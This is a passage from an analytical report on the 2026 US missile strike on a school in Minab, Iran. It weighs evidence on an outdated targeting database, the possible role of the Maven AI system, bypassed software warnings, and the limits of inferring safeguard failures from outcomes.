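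Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that under such pressure, supervision turns into rubber-stamping, because people tend to trust a machine's answer and have little time to question it. The group wants a law that guarantees operators at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks. Jack Shanahan, the retired officer who first ran Project Maven, also warned in Albergotti's article of "short-circuiting critical human review". Both warnings are plausible, but neither is a finding about Iran. To judge whether reviewers did more than approve Maven's suggestions, outsiders would need to know how many the reviewers rejected and why. The Pentagon does not appear to have published either. The inspector general's report on Maven might contain such figures, but it is classified.

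### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Many people have cited the strike as proof of what military AI does, or of what Hegseth's cuts have done. Four separate questions are involved, and the evidence on them is uneven:

| Question | State of the public evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| What harm did the strike do? | Well established, except for the exact number of dead |
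| Was there a data error? | Strongly supported by several leaks, with no published official finding |
| Did AI play a part? | Unsettled |
| Which safeguard failed? | Several candidates, one of them a bypassed warning, with no ranking of their importance |

#### The harm

Counts of the dead differ. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR story, put the toll at 165 or more. The chair of a UN fact-finding mission put it at more than 168, most of them girls, according to UN News (2026). Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. Twenty-five US senators gave a total of at least 175, including about 120 children, in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). If the senators are right, this was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

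The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base next door that day, and only the United States was using Tomahawks in the war. Its sources also described the military's preliminary finding of US responsibility. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported the same finding from two officials, and NPR also had a source for it. This is how the second test for leaks should work, although the three newsrooms cannot rule out having spoken to the same person.

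The government has been much slower to say so. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said publicly on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted the blame nor released any findings. Trump said that month that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until after the midterm elections. A month after those elections, it does not appear to have released them.

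#### The data error

The school building had once been part of the base. According to the New York Times, it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images show that the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened and a sports field was added. Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, noted that the school had its own website. Just Security points out that the naval buildings on the same block were a lawful target, so the dispute is only about the school.

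The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the site as military, according to people briefed on the inquiry, and officers at Central Command used that data to set the missile's coordinates. Later reports, which the senators summarise, added that an analyst had noticed the change as early as 2019 but recorded it in a software tool not connected to the database that planners use for strikes. Staff then looked at the site several more times over the years without correcting the database.

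None of these accounts comes from a published investigation, but they are consistent with each other and with the satellite images, which anyone can inspect, and officials have not contradicted them. Trump conceded that old intelligence or a mistake was "possible". A US official defending the slow investigation told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps.

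#### The part played by AI

Reporters immediately asked whether AI had a role. Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. No answer appears to be public.

Press reports in March mostly suggested that technology had not caused the strike. The New York Times reported that investigators had looked into AI models and other software, and that officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. The sources thought that software comparing old and new images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike.

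These accounts are too early and too narrow to settle the matter. The investigating officer did not hand in a report until April. "AI caused it" can also mean at least four things:

1. AI software picked the school as a new target. This is unlikely, because the building had been in the military's data for years.
2. Software took the old entry and moved it up the list or matched it to a missile. This is quite possible, given what officials say Maven did in the war, but no public evidence shows that it happened here.
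3. Software that could have spotted the change did not, or nobody ran it. Albergotti reports that reviewers who notice something odd can ask for a computer comparison of images, and that it was unclear whether anyone did.
4. The speed of AI-assisted planning left people less time to check. This is plausible, but planners had weeks before the war to check a building that wasn't going to move.

An official who denies the first can honestly say that AI didn't choose the school. The other three would remain open.

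#### The failed safeguard

Several checks should have caught the error. Central Command's officers are responsible for verifying what intelligence agencies give them, and when data is old, staff are expected to update it with recent imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Reviewers also check targets in the day or two before a strike. Either staff missed the school in all of these checks, or some of the checks never took place.

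The most specific report of a failure came in July, when CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026), which summarises CNN's story, says that the alerts were built into the software used to develop targets. Two of the sources said that commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the Minab strike. If that is right, the technical safeguard worked, and the failure was one of compliance that better software would not have prevented.

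Critics also point to the cuts in civilian protection. Wes Bryant, who ran harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center until the cuts, told the Associated Press that work to update the list of sites the military must not strike stopped under Hegseth. ProPublica overstated the cuts when it wrote that the civilian protection mission was "dissolved", since the inspector general found a much smaller center still in place. Bryant knows the work first-hand but is an aggrieved former employee. He said everyone knew the list was out of date when he worked there, which was partly under Biden. Nobody can say whether his colleagues would have reviewed one particular school in Minab by February 2026 if the work had continued.

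Because of their timing, the missed 2019 note and the years without a correction can't count as erosion since January 2025, but the bypassed warnings and the halted work on the list can, if the reports are accurate.

Directive 3000.09 barely applies to the strike. A Tomahawk sent to coordinates that officers have chosen isn't an autonomous weapon under the directive, so it needs no senior review. The strike easily meets the June official's standard because there was a human in the loop, although that person had the wrong information.

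### Why outcomes seldom show which safeguard failed

In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA, using old maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Its director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin". The accident looks much like the one in Minab, but it happened before Maven existed and before Hegseth was defense secretary. Accidents of this kind can have quite different causes, so observers can't identify the cause from the outcome alone.

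A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 10 mistakes, such as a school marked as a barracks, and three separate checks each catch 90 percent of the mistakes that reach them. Each mistake then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through all three checks, so the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 1 percent. With only two checks, that chance rises to almost 10 percent.

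A wrong strike is good evidence that a check was missing, because wrong strikes were nearly ten times as likely when one was. But it doesn't show which of the three checks was missing, since the result would be the same for any of them. To find that out, an investigator has to see who looked at the target, when, and what information they had.

Real checks are also less independent than the ones in the example, and three checks that rely on one database can amount to a single check. In Minab, the officers who set the coordinates and the people who reviewed them apparently relied on the same outdated entry. Albergotti's sources explained that a reviewer with old information and no earlier image for comparison had little reason to doubt the target.

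Safeguards can also fail without causing harm. If commanders bypassed the warnings for many targets, as CNN's sources suggest, most of those strikes probably hit what they were meant to hit. The safeguard would still have failed each time, but only the bypass at the school became news.

### Why "no known incident" proves little

Alex Plitsas, a national security analyst for CNN, said during the war that the United States had struck about 5,000 targets and that the school was the only accident of its kind anyone had heard of. NewsBusters, a conservative media watchdog, published a transcript. One in 5,000 is a low rate, and Plitsas may be right that errors on this scale are rare.

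The absence of an accident is much weaker evidence about the safeguards. In the example above, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 99 percent with all three checks in place and still 90 percent with one missing. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that all three were in place should raise that estimate to only 52 percent after learning that there had been no accident.

The word "known" weakens the argument further. The world learned about Minab because the building was full of children, Iranian media published video, and reporters could compare satellite images. If the same kind of error led a missile to hit an empty warehouse, probably nobody outside the military would find out, and the military itself might not either. The early stages of its damage assessment cover basic questions, such as whether a strike hit and damaged the intended target. As far as anyone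 has reported, the missile that hit the school was given the school's coordinates, so those stages might not reveal the error. The third stage, in which analysts go back over all the intelligence, is most likely to reveal that the target was wrong from the start. Nobody had ordered that stage for the school by early July, despite worldwide attention.
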